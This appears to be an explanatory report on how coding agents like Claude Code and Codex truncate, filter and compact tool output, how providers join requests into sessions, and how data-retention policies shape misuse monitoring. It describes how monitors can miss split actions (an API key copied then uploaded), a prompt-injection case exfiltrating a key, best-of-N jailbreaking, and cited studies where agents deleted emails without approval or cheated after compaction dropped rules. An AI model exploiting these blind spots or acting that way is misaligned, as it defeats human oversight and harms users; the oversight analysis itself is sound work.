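When a command succeeds, an output of 29,000 characters reaches the provider whole, but one of 31,000 characters arrives as a file path and a preview. The preview is about 2,000 bytes long, according to a book on Claude Code by zhanghandong, which may describe a different version. AIWG's *Disk-Based Output Patterns*, a guide from another outside project, reports that before version 2.1.2 the client cut long output at 30,000 characters. Claude can now open the saved file and read any part of it, but if it doesn't, the provider receives less than it used to.

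When a command fails, Claude Code takes its excerpt from a 30,000-character window of the output by default. Users can widen the window to 150,000 characters with the variable `BASH_MAX_OUTPUT_LENGTH`, but the excerpt stays the same size. Anthropic doesn't say which part of a longer output the window covers. If it covers the beginning, the excerpt could miss the last lines of a very long build log, where the error often is.

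The user may not have chosen these values. According to Anthropic's *Environment variables*, a settings file in a project can set a variable for everyone who works on it, and an organisation's administrator can override that setting. Two sessions could therefore cut the same output at different points.

If a command is still running after its time limit, two minutes by default, Claude Code usually moves it to the background. The tool result then contains a notice and the path of the file where the output is being saved. The provider receives the later output only if Claude reads that file.

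Claude Code's other tools have their own limits. When a file is too long to read at once, Claude gets the first page and a notice that the view is partial. A search by file name returns at most 100 files. A search inside files returns only the names of the matching files by default, and it skips anything that Git ignores. A search of the example project for a suspicious web address would therefore skip the packages in `node_modules` unless Claude named that folder. Claude Code also shrinks large images, so the provider may receive a screenshot with less detail than the original.

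Codex's rules for cutting tool output have changed several times. In *Bluesky Thread*, Kellogg (2025) relayed developer Mario Zechner's complaint that Codex kept only the first and last 128 lines of long output. Zechner thought this was why the model kept going in circles. Two days later, a code change by Ibrahim (2025), *Add the utility to truncate by tokens (#6746)*, started moving Codex to token limits, which vary by model family. OpenAI's *Sample Configuration* gives 12,000 tokens per tool output as an example, but if the user sets no limit, Codex uses a default for the model.

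When Codex shortens a command's output, it states the original token count and marks where text was removed, so the provider can tell how much is missing. The client still has the full output then. In the source-code change *Move exec command truncation into ExecCommandToolOutput (#14169)*, the record of a command has fields for the raw output and its original length, but none for the path of a saved copy. To get the missing middle, the model has to run the command again, unless it saved the output to a file the first time.

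Codex also limits how much raw output it collects. It combines a program's two output streams, one for normal output and one for errors. It used to add the normal output first, which could reach the limit and leave no room for the errors. A change by Bediako, *Fix: cap aggregated exec output consistently*, divides the space between the two.

These limits belong to the two clients, and another client can cut text differently or not at all.

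### Filters in the model's own commands

A model that expects long output can shorten it in the command itself. The methods differ in what happens to the rest of the text:

```sh
npm test 2>&1 | tail -n 20                      # discards all but the last 20 lines
npm test > test.log 2>&1; tail -n 20 test.log   # keeps everything in a local file
npm test 2>&1 | grep "failed"                   # discards lines without "failed"
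npm test 2>/dev/null                            # discards the error stream
```

The last command would remove nearly the whole test report, because Jest prints its results to the error stream.

Filtering can also hide a failure. When a command line joins several programs with `;` or `|`, the shell normally returns only the exit code of the last one. In step 3 that program is `tail`, which succeeds even if the tests fail. Claude Code would then count the result as a success, and the only sign of a failed test would be in the 20 lines of text. To avoid this, the command can save the tests' exit code and return it at the end.

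Models also filter what they read from files. Kellogg noticed that GPT-5 in Codex often read only a narrow range of lines, using a command such as `sed -n`. The provider then has only those lines of the file.

The provider can read these filters in the tool call, so it knows what kind of text is missing. Another coding agent tries to undo some of them. Its documentation, *Bash tool runtime*, describes an optional correction to pipes at the end of a command, so the client can capture the output before the pipe filters it.

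### How often agents suppress output

*Ask the Tool, Don't Guess* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this habit as part of research on caching. While a tool runs, the provider's server has to guess how long the wait will be to decide whether to keep the cached conversation in memory. The paper proposed using the tool's own progress messages instead, which required recovering messages that agents were hiding.

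One paper reports a test of an agent using the model Qwen 3.8 Flash on 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real bugs in Python projects. Commands that used `tail`, a quiet option or a redirect to a file took up five-sixths of the tool time. In one example, a build of the scikit-learn library took 232 seconds. The compiler worked through 66 files, and the agent's command kept only the last five lines of output.

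Five-sixths is a share of time, not the share of commands that the agent filtered or the share of their text that it lost. A few slow commands can take up most of the time. In about 3,000 public runs of another agent setup, fewer than 3% of the tool calls accounted for almost two-thirds of it. But the slow commands are mostly installations, builds and test suites, which can have many side effects, so an investigator would often want their output most.

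The amount of output suppressed also varies by model. Liu and colleagues compared four models on the same tasks and found a usable progress signal for about a third to about half of the running time of long calls, depending on how much output the model suppressed. The five-sixths figure comes from one model on one benchmark, so typical sessions in Claude Code or Codex CLI could be quite different.

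In another test, the researchers removed the filters and let the agent read the full output. Its success rate barely changed, but the number of commands with a non-zero exit code rose from 298 to 753, probably because `tail` had been replacing the exit codes of failed commands with its own.

### Compressors, redaction and access rules

Other software can shorten output without any sign of it in the model's command. Output compressors such as RTK do this to save tokens. RTK's hook rewrites shell commands so that RTK runs the original program and returns a condensed version of the program's output. A compressor might replace 600 lines about passing tests with a count. If the tool result reads `612 passed`, the provider may not know whether Jest or the compressor wrote that line.

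Redaction removes secrets such as passwords and API keys, which can get into the output without the user asking for them. Tan and colleagues describe a case where text on a web page or in a README leads an agent to call a tool that reads a key and returns it "for debugging".

A redaction hook that looks for known formats can miss a key that another program has encoded. Tan and colleagues' search for planted strings has a similar limit. It can decode some simple encodings, but they don't claim that it finds compressed or encrypted data.

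For oversight, the provider needs to know that a command read a password and what happened to the password next, but it rarely needs the password's value. If a redactor replaces each secret with its own label, such as `[SECRET-1]`, the provider can still follow that secret from one command to another. The provider may not learn that the output contained a secret if the redactor deletes the whole line instead.

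Access rules can keep a file's contents out of the conversation. An example settings file from Anthropic stops Claude Code from reading `.env`, where many projects keep passwords, and everything in a folder called `secrets`. Such rules also stop Claude from editing the files. If Claude tries to read one, the provider still learns of the attempt.

The rules cover Claude Code's own file tools and some shell commands, but not every program the agent starts. In step 5, the development server could still load a database password from `.env` unless a sandbox blocked it. The agent's work would then depend on a file that neither the model nor the provider had read.

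### Scripts that process results for the model

Codex has a code mode, in which the model writes a script that calls several tools and works with their results. The model receives only the script's final output. Codex cuts that output at 10,000 tokens by default, according to the source-code change *Add model-controlled truncation for code mode results (#14258)*, but the model can set a different limit. The limit doesn't apply to the individual tool results the script receives.

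Codex runs the script on the user's machine, so intermediate results from local tools stay there unless the script includes them in its output. This would not apply to tools that run on OpenAI's servers.

If the script ran on the provider's servers, the client would have to send every local result there, and the provider would receive data that its model never read. Where the script runs therefore matters more for oversight than whether the model reads the intermediate data.

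Suppose a developer asks the agent to remove inactive customer accounts. The model writes a script that uses a database tool to find accounts with no orders since 2023, calls a deletion tool for each one, and prints "Removed 214 accounts". The provider has the full script, including the rule for choosing accounts, but not the list of deleted accounts. It also doesn't receive the 214 deletions as separate tool calls, because the model wrote a single loop, so a monitor that counted the model's tool calls would count one.

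Shell scripts already run without sending their intermediate results to the model, and code mode extends this to the agent's other tools, which would otherwise return each result.

### When the missing lines matter

Even without `tail`, the client would have cut the output of step 3. If each line has 60 characters, the log has 240,000. The table below shows roughly what each client would have sent if the model had run only `npm test`. The Codex figure uses the example limit of 12,000 tokens and assumes four characters per token, which is close to the fallback estimate in the code change *feat: use actual tokenizer for unified_exec truncation (#5514)*.

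| Command and client | Text sent from the log | Lines | Share of the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| With `tail -n 20`, either client | The end | 20 | 0.5% |
| Plain `npm test`, Claude Code, tests pass | The first 2,000 characters | 33 | 0.8% |
| Plain `npm test`, Claude Code, a test fails | 10,000 characters from the start and end | 167 | 4% |
| Plain `npm test`, Codex CLI | 48,000 characters from the start and end | 800 | 20% |

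Jest prints its totals at the end, so if the tests passed in Claude Code, the 33-line preview would stop long before them. The 20 lines from `tail`, though fewer, would probably be more useful to the model and to anyone at the provider checking its work.

In many sessions, the missing lines don't matter. For example, they might list the tests that passed, while the last 20 lines name the failing test, show the expected and actual values, and give the totals. The log would then contain everything someone needed to judge the repair in step 4.

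But suppose line 1,312 reads `Connected to db.shop.example/production` and the next line reads `Cleared table: orders`. A wrong setting has connected the tests to the live database, and one test has deleted real orders. The other tests can carry on normally, so the last 20 lines could be the same as in the harmless case. Twenty lines chosen at random would include the line about the deleted orders in only one run out of 200 on average. The developer could still find that line in `test.log`, but there would be no log if the command had piped the tests straight into `tail`.

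Sending the whole log would take about 60,000 tokens, compared with 300 for the last 20 lines. In a session that resends its history, the result of step 3 appears in three requests, so the client would send 180,000 tokens instead of 900. The log would also take up 6% of a one-million-token context window.

The full log might include customer records or keys that the tests printed, which the developer may prefer to keep on their own machine. Truncation protects this data poorly because it selects text by position. The provider would still receive a key printed in the last 20 lines, but might not receive a harmless line that explained an accident.

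A client can avoid part of this trade-off by giving the model the short version and keeping the full one separately. Liu and colleagues built software that copies the complete output to a side file before `tail` discards most of it. The agent still receives the same text, and in their tests the software made no significant difference to its success rate, number of steps or token use. The copy doesn't include lines that a `grep` in the middle of a pipeline has removed. It also stays in the environment where the command ran, so on a developer's computer the provider would receive it only if the client sent it.

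## How compaction shortens the record of a long session

Unlike truncation, which keeps text from ever reaching the provider, compaction removes text that the provider has already received. That text is missing only from later requests, and the provider can still consult it if it stored a copy.

The example session never comes near the limit of the context window. If the developer kept working in the session for days, the text of `package.json` would eventually drop out of the requests. By then the provider might have received that text hundreds of times, but it would never have received the 3,980 lines that stayed in `test.log`.

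### When compaction starts and what replaces the history

Coding agents usually compact a conversation when it fills 90 to 95% of the context window, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). In Claude Code, the threshold depends on the model and the user's settings. For example, `/autocompact 500k` sets it to 500,000 tokens. Users can also compact the conversation at any time by typing `/compact`.

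The simplest method is for the client to ask the model for a summary. Bolin explains that in an early version of Codex, the `/compact` command sent the whole conversation to the model with instructions to summarise it. The client then used the summary as the new beginning of the conversation.

Claude Code also replaces the conversation with a summary. Anthropic says the summary keeps the user's requests and key code snippets, but may lose detailed instructions from early in the session. Afterwards, the client reloads most of the material it loaded at startup and re-reads up to five recently modified files. For a file of more than 5,000 tokens, it sends only the path. These fresh copies can give the provider new information. For example, if a formatter changed the source file after step 4, the provider might not receive the formatted text until after a compaction.

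By January 2026, Codex had moved to a special compaction endpoint on OpenAI's servers, `/responses/compact`. When the conversation passes a set limit, the client sends the history there. The server returns a shorter list of items, which the client puts at the start of its next ordinary request. In a sample response from OpenAI, the list contains the user's original message in plain text, then a compaction item with encrypted content. OpenAI also offers automatic compaction within ordinary requests, which can happen partway through a response.

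Anthropic has two server-side compaction methods for developers who build their own agents, both in beta. One starts automatically at a token threshold, which is 150,000 by default according to AWS's *Compaction*, a guide for customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud. The server has the model summarise the conversation, returns the summary in a compaction block, and continues from the summary. With the newer method, compaction on demand, the client decides when to request the block and then replaces the old messages with it. Anthropic's *Compaction overview* recommends this method wherever it is available, partly because the client can keep the most recent messages word for word.

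The server can also clear old tool results without summarising anything. Anthropic's *Context editing* states that, by default, clearing starts when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens, and the server keeps the results of the three most recent tool calls. It replaces each older result with a short placeholder and leaves the tool calls themselves in place, so after 50 steps the model might have all 50 commands but the output of only three.

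| Method | What replaces the old text | Does the client still send the old text? |
|---|---|---|
| Summary at the client's request | A readable summary | No |
| OpenAI's compaction endpoint | An encrypted item, plus any items the server kept | No, apart from the kept items |
| OpenAI's automatic compaction | An encrypted item | It can, but it may leave it out |
| Anthropic's compaction on demand | A readable, signed summary | No, apart from any recent messages it keeps |
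| Anthropic's compaction at a threshold | A readable summary | Usually, but the server drops it before the model reads the request |
| Anthropic's clearing of tool results | A placeholder for each result | Yes |

When Anthropic's server clears tool results, the provider still receives them, and only the model's copy of the conversation gets shorter. To see them, a monitor would need to read the request before the server edits it.

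### Rebuilding a session from a few requests

Suppose each step of a session, meaning a tool call and its result, adds 2,000 tokens. After 50 steps, a client that resends its history sends a 100,000-token request containing every step. If a 4,000-token summary then replaces the history, the next request is 4% as long, not counting instructions and reloaded files. That summary is fairly long compared with the one in an example from AWS, where the model condenses 180,000 tokens into 3,500, or about 2%.

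The session then grows again from the summary. After 48 more steps, the request is back at 100,000 tokens and contains the summary followed by steps 51 to 98 in full. The provider could recover the text of all 98 steps from two requests, those sent after steps 50 and 98.

In a session of 242 steps with four compactions, the client would send about 12.7 million tokens in total. The last request before each compaction and the last request of the session would add up to 500,000 tokens, about 4% of that. Those five requests would contain every step once, plus the four summaries. For a complete record, the provider would also need the model's closing message, which no request contains.

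The last request would still leave out auxiliary requests and subagents, which have separate histories. It may also omit steps the user abandoned by rewinding the conversation to an earlier message. If the client uses a persistent connection or a message thread, the last request contains only new material, so the provider would have to save the full history that its server assembled.

The provider also has to recognise the last request before a compaction. This is easy when the client uses the provider's own compaction service. If a developer's own software writes the summary, the provider may notice only when the next request is much shorter. It could hold the latest request from each session and save it permanently if the next one doesn't begin with the same text. Under zero data retention, it normally couldn't save either request.

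### Who can read an encrypted compaction item

The client stores OpenAI's compaction item and sends it back, but the user can't read it. OpenAI's server can decrypt it when it arrives.

Bolin says that for customers with zero data retention, OpenAI doesn't keep the encrypted blocks that carry the model's reasoning between requests, but does keep the key to decrypt them. Compaction items use the same field, `encrypted_content`, so OpenAI probably handles them the same way. If so, the user stores the compaction item between requests but can't decrypt it, and OpenAI can decrypt it only while answering a request that includes it. If the user deletes the local copy, there is nothing left to decrypt.

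Decrypting the item might not produce an account a person could follow. Bolin describes it as preserving the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation, and OpenAI says it isn't intended for humans to interpret. Neither description makes clear whether the decrypted content is ordinary text. If it isn't, a safety classifier designed to read text could make little use of it, although OpenAI could perhaps question a model that had the item in its context.

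The encrypted item can also contain information that used to be in plain text. If a developer adds a tool mid-conversation, automatic compaction moves the tool's definition into the item. Someone who read only the plain text of later requests might not learn that the tool was available.

Anthropic signs its on-demand summaries. The user can read a summary, but the server returns an error if the client has altered it. The signature shows that the text came from Anthropic's service, but not that the summary is complete.

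### What summaries leave out

*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent was asked to review an email inbox and suggest deletions, but not to act until told. The agent used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. Before compaction, it deleted nothing in any of 100 sessions. After compaction and a message such as "continue", it deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had left out the instruction to wait. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the missing instruction was an important cause but not the only one.

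In a larger test, the researchers planted instructions in long conversations and found that compaction preserved 17% of them on average. They also tested 126 constraints people had written in GitHub issues, and no method preserved more than 28.6% of those. Most of the models were small, and many of the conversations were made by joining unrelated ones to reach 100,000 tokens. Retention reached about 90% on one dataset when the conversations were 10,000 tokens long.

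Salle and colleagues obtained a much better result from 44 real Claude Code sessions. Users had given 269 constraints, and the next summary preserved 81% of them. Summaries lost 6% of requirements about what to build, but 36% of instructions about how to work and 37% of instructions about what to leave alone. A summary would therefore be much more likely to lose "don't touch the payments folder" than "add a discount field".

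Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary focuses on what it needs to continue the task. If the summary leaves out a requirement, the model can often recover it from the files it has already written, but a rule about the model's own behaviour may exist only in the conversation.

An agent loses more information when it summarises an earlier summary. Researchers gave agents three rules against cheating on a task that involved recreating an existing program. On average, the first summary omitted about one rule and the tenth omitted about two. GPT-5.3-Codex omitted an average of 2.73 of the three rules per summary, while Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51. Newer models may do better. Compaction didn't explain why some agents cheated, because they began cheating before the first compaction.

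*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured how often agents broke rules before and after compaction. Across 1,323 test runs with seven models, the violation rate rose from 0% before compaction to 30% afterwards. After compaction, the rate was 0% when the summary kept the rule and 38% when it didn't.

A developer who judges an agent by its finished work may not notice any of this. In Salle and colleagues' tests, compacting earlier made little difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. They also cite a 2025 study by Lindenbauer and colleagues, in which agents whose old tool output was replaced with a placeholder solved about as many coding tasks as agents whose old output was summarised, and cost less to run. Old output may still matter to an investigator even if the agent has little use for it.

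Summaries can leave out failed attempts. *SemaClaw* (2026) describes an agent whose summaries keep active constraints, open decisions and completed work, but discard the exploration that led to them. Six failed attempts to log in to a server could then shrink to "connected to the server". The default prompt in Anthropic's software development kit does include an instruction to record errors and approaches that didn't work. But a model may still omit them, since models given Salle and colleagues' prompt dropped many lasting constraints despite an instruction to include them.

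Compaction can also drop a warning that appears only once. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that models tend to overemphasise the repeated parts of a session when they summarise it, whether or not those parts matter later. A summary could keep an error message that appeared 40 times and omit a single line about a production database. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a case in which compaction removes an earlier observation about a wrapper (code around another component), and the agent then wrongly recommends deleting the wrapper.

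Summaries can also introduce errors. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) includes distorted facts and lost progress among its six categories of compaction error. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) points out that an agent can't tell whether a statement in the summary is a fact from its environment or a guess made while summarising. In 29 of the 35 failed runs it analysed, the action that caused the failure carried out a specific entry in the summary. A provider that reads the summary later can't tell facts from guesses either, unless it kept the original text.

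### A monitor that reads only the current request

*KVMem* (2026) expresses the problem mathematically. If *C*(*H*) is the compacted form of a history *H*, two different histories, *H*₁ and *H*₂, can satisfy *C*(*H*₁) = *C*(*H*₂). A reader then cannot tell from the compacted text which history was the real one.

Suppose a user says early in one session, "Never run anything against the production database," and in another session the user gives no such rule. Compaction reduces both sessions to the same summary: "Order table redesigned. Next step: apply the change to production." The agent then applies the change in both. This breaks the user's rule in the first session but not the second, and a monitor that reads only the current request can't distinguish them.

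The monitor can also raise a false alarm. If the user approved a large deletion at step 10 and the summary leaves out the approval, the deletion at step 60 may look unauthorised.

Compaction can also separate two actions that are suspicious only together. Suppose the agent copies an API key into `notes.txt` at step 20 and uploads that file at step 70, with a compaction after step 50. The request after the upload contains the summary and the last 20 steps. Unless the summary mentions the key, the upload looks like one of ordinary notes.

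The summary usually comes from the same model that took the actions, so the monitor relies on the agent's account of its own work. The user can also influence the summary, for instance by typing `/compact focus on the API changes`. For compaction on demand, Anthropic's server screens custom summary instructions with a classifier and writes no summary if the classifier flags them. But a harmless request to focus on one part of the project can still produce a summary that omits the only mention of the key.

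One remedy is for the monitor to keep its own notes. Wang and colleagues built a tool that collects the user's constraints separately and adds them after the summary, which raised retention to over 90% in their three main scenarios. They designed it to help the agent, but a provider could keep a similar list for its monitor of the user's rules, the user's approvals and files that contain secrets. The provider would need to store at least this list for the whole session.

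The provider could also review the whole history without storing any requests, by doing so just before compaction, when its server already has all 100,000 tokens. The reviewer would find the key in `notes.txt` at step 20, but the upload at step 70 would not have happened yet.

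## How requests are joined into sessions and how long they are kept

The provider can connect an API key copied at step 20 with an upload at step 70 only if it knows that both steps belong to the same session and keeps the earlier request, or at least a note about it, until the later one arrives.

### What a single request leaves out

A request covers only one conversation, even when the client resends the whole history. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* describes misuse that becomes visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, for example, someone sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. Checking each request alone would not show that it was one of hundreds. If each attempt independently had a 1% chance of working, 300 attempts would have about a 95% chance of at least one success.

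Sometimes no single request looks odd. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* gives an example in which each request looks like ordinary research, but together they could reveal an attempted cyberattack. Detecting a stolen API key can also depend on earlier requests. Suppose a team normally uses its company's key to write JavaScript during office hours, and one night someone starts using it to examine network software. Neither the task nor the hour is suspicious by itself, so the provider would notice the change only if it knew how the key had been used before.

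An agent can also go wrong without anyone misusing it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) mentions an agent that keeps acting after the user has told it to stop. If compaction has removed that instruction, a monitor needs an earlier request that still contains it to recognise the problem.

### What ties requests together

The simplest way to link requests into a session is with a label, such as the session identifier in Claude Code's request headers. Anthropic points out that a proxy, a server that relays requests, can use this identifier to group all of a session's requests without reading their content. The provider relies on the client to use the label consistently.

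Developers who build their own agents can choose whether to send a label. Anthropic's interface has an optional `user_id` field for a value that identifies a user without revealing who they are, which Anthropic says it may use to help detect abuse. OpenAI has a similar field, the safety identifier, and *Safety best practices* recommends filling it with a hash of the username or email address. OpenAI can then tell that two requests came from the same user, but not whether they belong to the same session.

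The account links requests more reliably, because the provider's server checks the key or login before it answers. But an account can belong to one developer or to a company whose product has a million users.

The provider can also connect requests by comparing their text if the client resends its history, because each request then begins with most of the previous one. The match has to extend past the client's standard instructions, which thousands of unrelated sessions share, and it breaks whenever the client compacts the history. If the user rewinds the conversation and tries something else, two continuations share the same beginning.

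A session may not correspond to one task, even if it is reconstructed perfectly. SyFI TraceLab, a University of Washington collection with 665,453 model calls from Claude and Codex, defines a session as a continuous trace of work that often spans several user requests or problems. One session could contain a bug fix and an unrelated database change, and a week-long project could take five sessions.

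### Claude Code and the public API

Anthropic can join requests into sessions much more reliably for its own client, Claude Code, than for other people's clients. In its February 2026 study of agent autonomy, it says it can link Claude Code requests across sessions and follow a workflow from start to finish. For its public API, which customers use to run their own agents, it says it has "no reliable way" to group independent requests into sessions.

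This is why the study rated API tool calls one at a time. For each call, Claude had the earlier conversation but no record of what the agent did next or whether a later call used the result.

The sample also gave more weight to tasks that took many tool calls. An agent that made 500 calls had 500 chances of appearing in it, while one that made five had five. If Anthropic had been able to group the calls into sessions, it could have sampled sessions instead.

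In September, Anthropic argued that it needed to store data to find patterns across time and accounts. This can be consistent with what it said in February, because some patterns don't depend on sessions. A detector could find 300 variations of the same prompt in an unsorted collection of requests, or count how often an account triggers a classifier. The case of the API key in `notes.txt` would be harder, because the detector would need to know that the copying came before the upload and that both happened in the same project.

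### Where one piece of work splits

Subagents split even a single session into separate streams of requests. Suppose the developer asks why the shop's checkout page is slow, and the main agent starts three subagents to examine the database queries, the payment code and the browser code. Each subagent reads 30 files and returns a half-page report. The main conversation then contains three instructions and three reports, but the text of the 90 files is in the subagents' three streams.

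To rebuild this session, the provider would need the last request from each of the four histories, plus any from just before a compaction. Claude Code's identifiers show which subagent sent which request. If a client sends no such identifiers, the provider could still link the conversations by matching their text. The main agent's instruction normally appears near the start of the subagent's conversation, and the subagent's final message returns to the main conversation as a tool result. The provider's model wrote both texts, so the provider can search for them if the client hasn't changed them.

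A developer may also use several accounts for ordinary reasons, such as having an employer's account for work and a personal subscription at home. Anthropic warns that an employer's zero data retention doesn't cover sessions under a personal account or another organisation's key. Administrators can require developers to sign in to the right organisation. Otherwise, Anthropic could store the conversations from some sessions on a project but not from others.

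Claude is also available through several cloud services, and the company that handles the data depends on the service. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Amazon handles it on Bedrock, and Google handles it on the Google Cloud version of Claude that Google manages. Anthropic handles it on Microsoft Foundry, Claude Platform on AWS, and a second Google Cloud version that Anthropic manages. A company with one team on Bedrock and another on Foundry would therefore have its records split between Amazon and Anthropic.

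Many organisations put a gateway, a server that relays and controls model requests, between their developers and the provider. Anthropic lets an administrator require Claude Code to send all its model requests through a gateway. If the gateway uses one key for everybody, their requests may look to the provider like heavy use by a single customer. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes how the customer can supply an identifier for each user, which the gateway passes to the provider. The provider can then tell users apart and, if it finds abuse, act against the user responsible instead of the whole team.

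A gateway can also split one conversation between companies. Several companies may serve the same model, and according to its documentation, LLM Gateway normally chooses among them separately for each request. It can use a session identifier to keep a conversation with the same company. For Claude Code, it takes this identifier from the `user_id` field, where the client puts a session ID. It treats a request without an identifier as belonging to no session.

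Developers also combine models from different providers, for instance by planning a change with Claude and writing it with Codex. Anthropic would then have the plan, and OpenAI would have the edits and perhaps a copy of the plan. If a client switches models partway through a conversation and resends the history, the new provider receives many of the earlier steps in its first request, while the old provider receives nothing more. The operator of a gateway that handles both models could have a fuller record than either provider.

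### How long providers keep requests

The table below gives the main retention periods. The Claude Code periods come from Anthropic's *Data usage* page as of mid-2026, and the OpenAI API periods come from OpenAI's documentation as of late November.

| Customer or type of data | How long the provider keeps it |
|---|---|
| Claude Code on a consumer plan, user allows training | 5 years |
| Claude Code on a consumer plan, user doesn't allow training | 30 days |
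| Claude Code on a Team or Enterprise plan, or through the API | 30 days |
| Conversation sent with `/feedback` | 5 years |
| Transcript shared after rating a session | Up to 6 months |
| OpenAI API, logs for detecting abuse | Up to 30 days, with exceptions |
| OpenAI Responses API, stored responses | At least 30 days by default |
| Either provider, with zero data retention | Not stored after the response, with exceptions |

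A commercial customer without a special arrangement should probably assume that Anthropic keeps its requests for 30 days. Anthropic's *API and data retention* page, as it stood in November, seems to conflict with the third row, because it says that Anthropic doesn't keep conversation content by default, except for a few of its most capable models. But that statement is part of a description of how API features handle data, and the page refers readers to a separate commercial policy for the standard periods. The page also calls 30 days "standard" in its instructions for changing the setting.

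Anthropic's Compliance API lets an organisation retrieve records of how its members use Claude, which can include transcripts of local Claude Code sessions. Anthropic stores those transcripts for six years by default, but an organisation can set its own period. The API doesn't capture local sessions with zero data retention.

Under a zero data retention arrangement, Anthropic can still briefly hold data in memory for prompt caching and keep usage statistics from Claude Code. Some API features also need storage. Batch processing, for example, keeps data for 29 days, and the arrangement doesn't cover that data.

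If Anthropic's automated systems flag a session, the company may keep the inputs and outputs for up to two years, even with zero data retention. But it can keep only the text it still has when the session is flagged. If a classifier flags step 60 in a session that was compacted after step 50, the full text of the first 50 steps will already be gone unless Anthropic kept it because of an earlier flag.

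OpenAI's logs can contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI offers two ways to exclude customer content from these logs. Modified Abuse Monitoring changes only the logs, so other features can still store conversations. Zero data retention also stops the Responses API from storing a response, even if the client requests it. Both exclude "customer content", wording that seems to allow OpenAI to keep classifier outputs. OpenAI could then keep a history of warnings about an account without any stored text to explain them.

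OpenAI makes one exception to zero data retention. It keeps images for manual review if they may show child sexual abuse, because US law requires it to report such material.

### The dispute over Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic introduced a 30-day storage requirement with Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. It classed them as Covered Models, a category for models whose capabilities make misuse riskier. The two share an underlying model, but Fable has extra safeguards and is generally available, while Mythos is only for approved partners.

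Little changed for consumers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations. The requirement mainly affected organisations with zero data retention. The server returned an error if they sent a request to Fable 5 without turning storage on. A customer using Anthropic's API could turn storage on for a single workspace, a separate area within its account, and keep zero data retention everywhere else.

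Anthropic promised that none of its staff could read stored conversations by default. If an automated system flagged something, one of a small group of approved reviewers could look at it, and a log that the reviewers couldn't alter would record the access.

According to Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Anthropic acknowledged in a report that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have ...". It also said the policy could hurt its business if competitors didn't follow.

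*Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) reports that customers objected and that Microsoft restricted its employees' use of the models. Willing also writes that storing proprietary data violates European data protection law and other privacy rules. That seems too sweeping, since companies routinely let suppliers store sensitive data under contract. Anthropic describes a more practical obstacle, which is that a business may have to notify all its customers, change contracts and meet internal rules on storage and auditing when it adds another company that holds sensitive data.

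Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic had meanwhile said it wouldn't impose the same requirement on its latest Opus model. A company could therefore still run Claude Code with zero data retention, but not with Anthropic's most capable models.

On August 19, OpenAI said it would continue to offer zero data retention for its frontier models and previewed a system called Private Safety Processing. It said its existing checks for customers with zero data retention evaluated each interaction separately. The new system would analyse related interactions together. The text would be kept either in storage that the customer controls or in OpenAI's storage, encrypted with the customer's keys. OpenAI would receive only the category and severity of an alert. The customer would receive the full alert and could share the text with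 OpenAI, for example to appeal a decision.

Anthropic announced its own version, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on September 1. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* says Anthropic designed the system with more than 100 customers, including banks, hospitals and law firms. EFS lets a customer keep the monitoring data in its own cloud account, under its own encryption keys. Anthropic's automated systems search a rolling window of that data for signs of serious misuse or stolen credentials and send what they find to the customer. Until EFS was ready, eligible customers could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention.

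This ended the storage requirement only for customers that received the temporary exception, though some coverage, including Willing's headline, presented it as ending the requirement altogether. EFS still depends on someone keeping the text.

The first version of EFS began reaching customers on November 23. Metz reports that it requires customers to keep prompts and responses for 30 days in their own cloud storage. The cloud service runs Anthropic's software, which does occasional 15-minute scans. Metz also reports that when the software finds a possible problem, Anthropic receives an alert too, but can't access the related conversation. The September announcement didn't include this detail.

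### The terms in December 2026

The most recent terms, from late November, keep the default retention period at 30 days. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies this to versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Fable and Mythos. Anthropic added the two 5.2 models to the list on November 9. For other Claude models, including Opus, the customer's existing arrangement applies.

The same page says that zero data retention isn't available where customers can use Covered Models. As a temporary exception, eligible organisations can use any of the three Fable versions with zero data retention for their own internal applications while they wait for EFS. Anthropic can withdraw this exception, and the page doesn't extend it to Mythos. EFS has started, but it is reaching customers in phases.

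OpenAI's documentation now lists zero data retention with Private Safety Processing as an option, but OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for ordinary zero data retention for a particular customer. It must give written notice, and can then apply either Private Retention or Safety Retention instead.

| Arrangement | Where the conversation is | Who can review it after a flag |
|---|---|---|
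| Covered Models, direct from Anthropic | With Anthropic for at least 30 days | Approved Anthropic reviewers |
| Covered Models on Bedrock or Google Cloud's Agent Platform | In the cloud provider's environment | Depends on the cloud provider's terms |
| Fable with temporary zero data retention | Not stored unless an exception applies | Anthropic, if it keeps the flagged text |
| EFS with customer storage and automated review | In the customer's cloud account for 30 days | The customer |
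| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | The customer |
| OpenAI, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing | Encrypted on OpenAI's infrastructure | No one at OpenAI, unless the law requires it |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | With OpenAI, if a classifier flags it | OpenAI reviewers |

Whether Anthropic keeps a record of a local coding agent's conversation can therefore depend on the model. If an organisation has zero data retention, Anthropic normally stores none of its developers' conversations with Opus in Claude Code, but under the default terms it stores their conversations with Fable for at least 30 days.

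These systems are for businesses. The Next Web, citing Axios, reports that Private Safety Processing doesn't cover consumer ChatGPT plans, which never had zero data retention.

### Finding misuse without collecting a company's code

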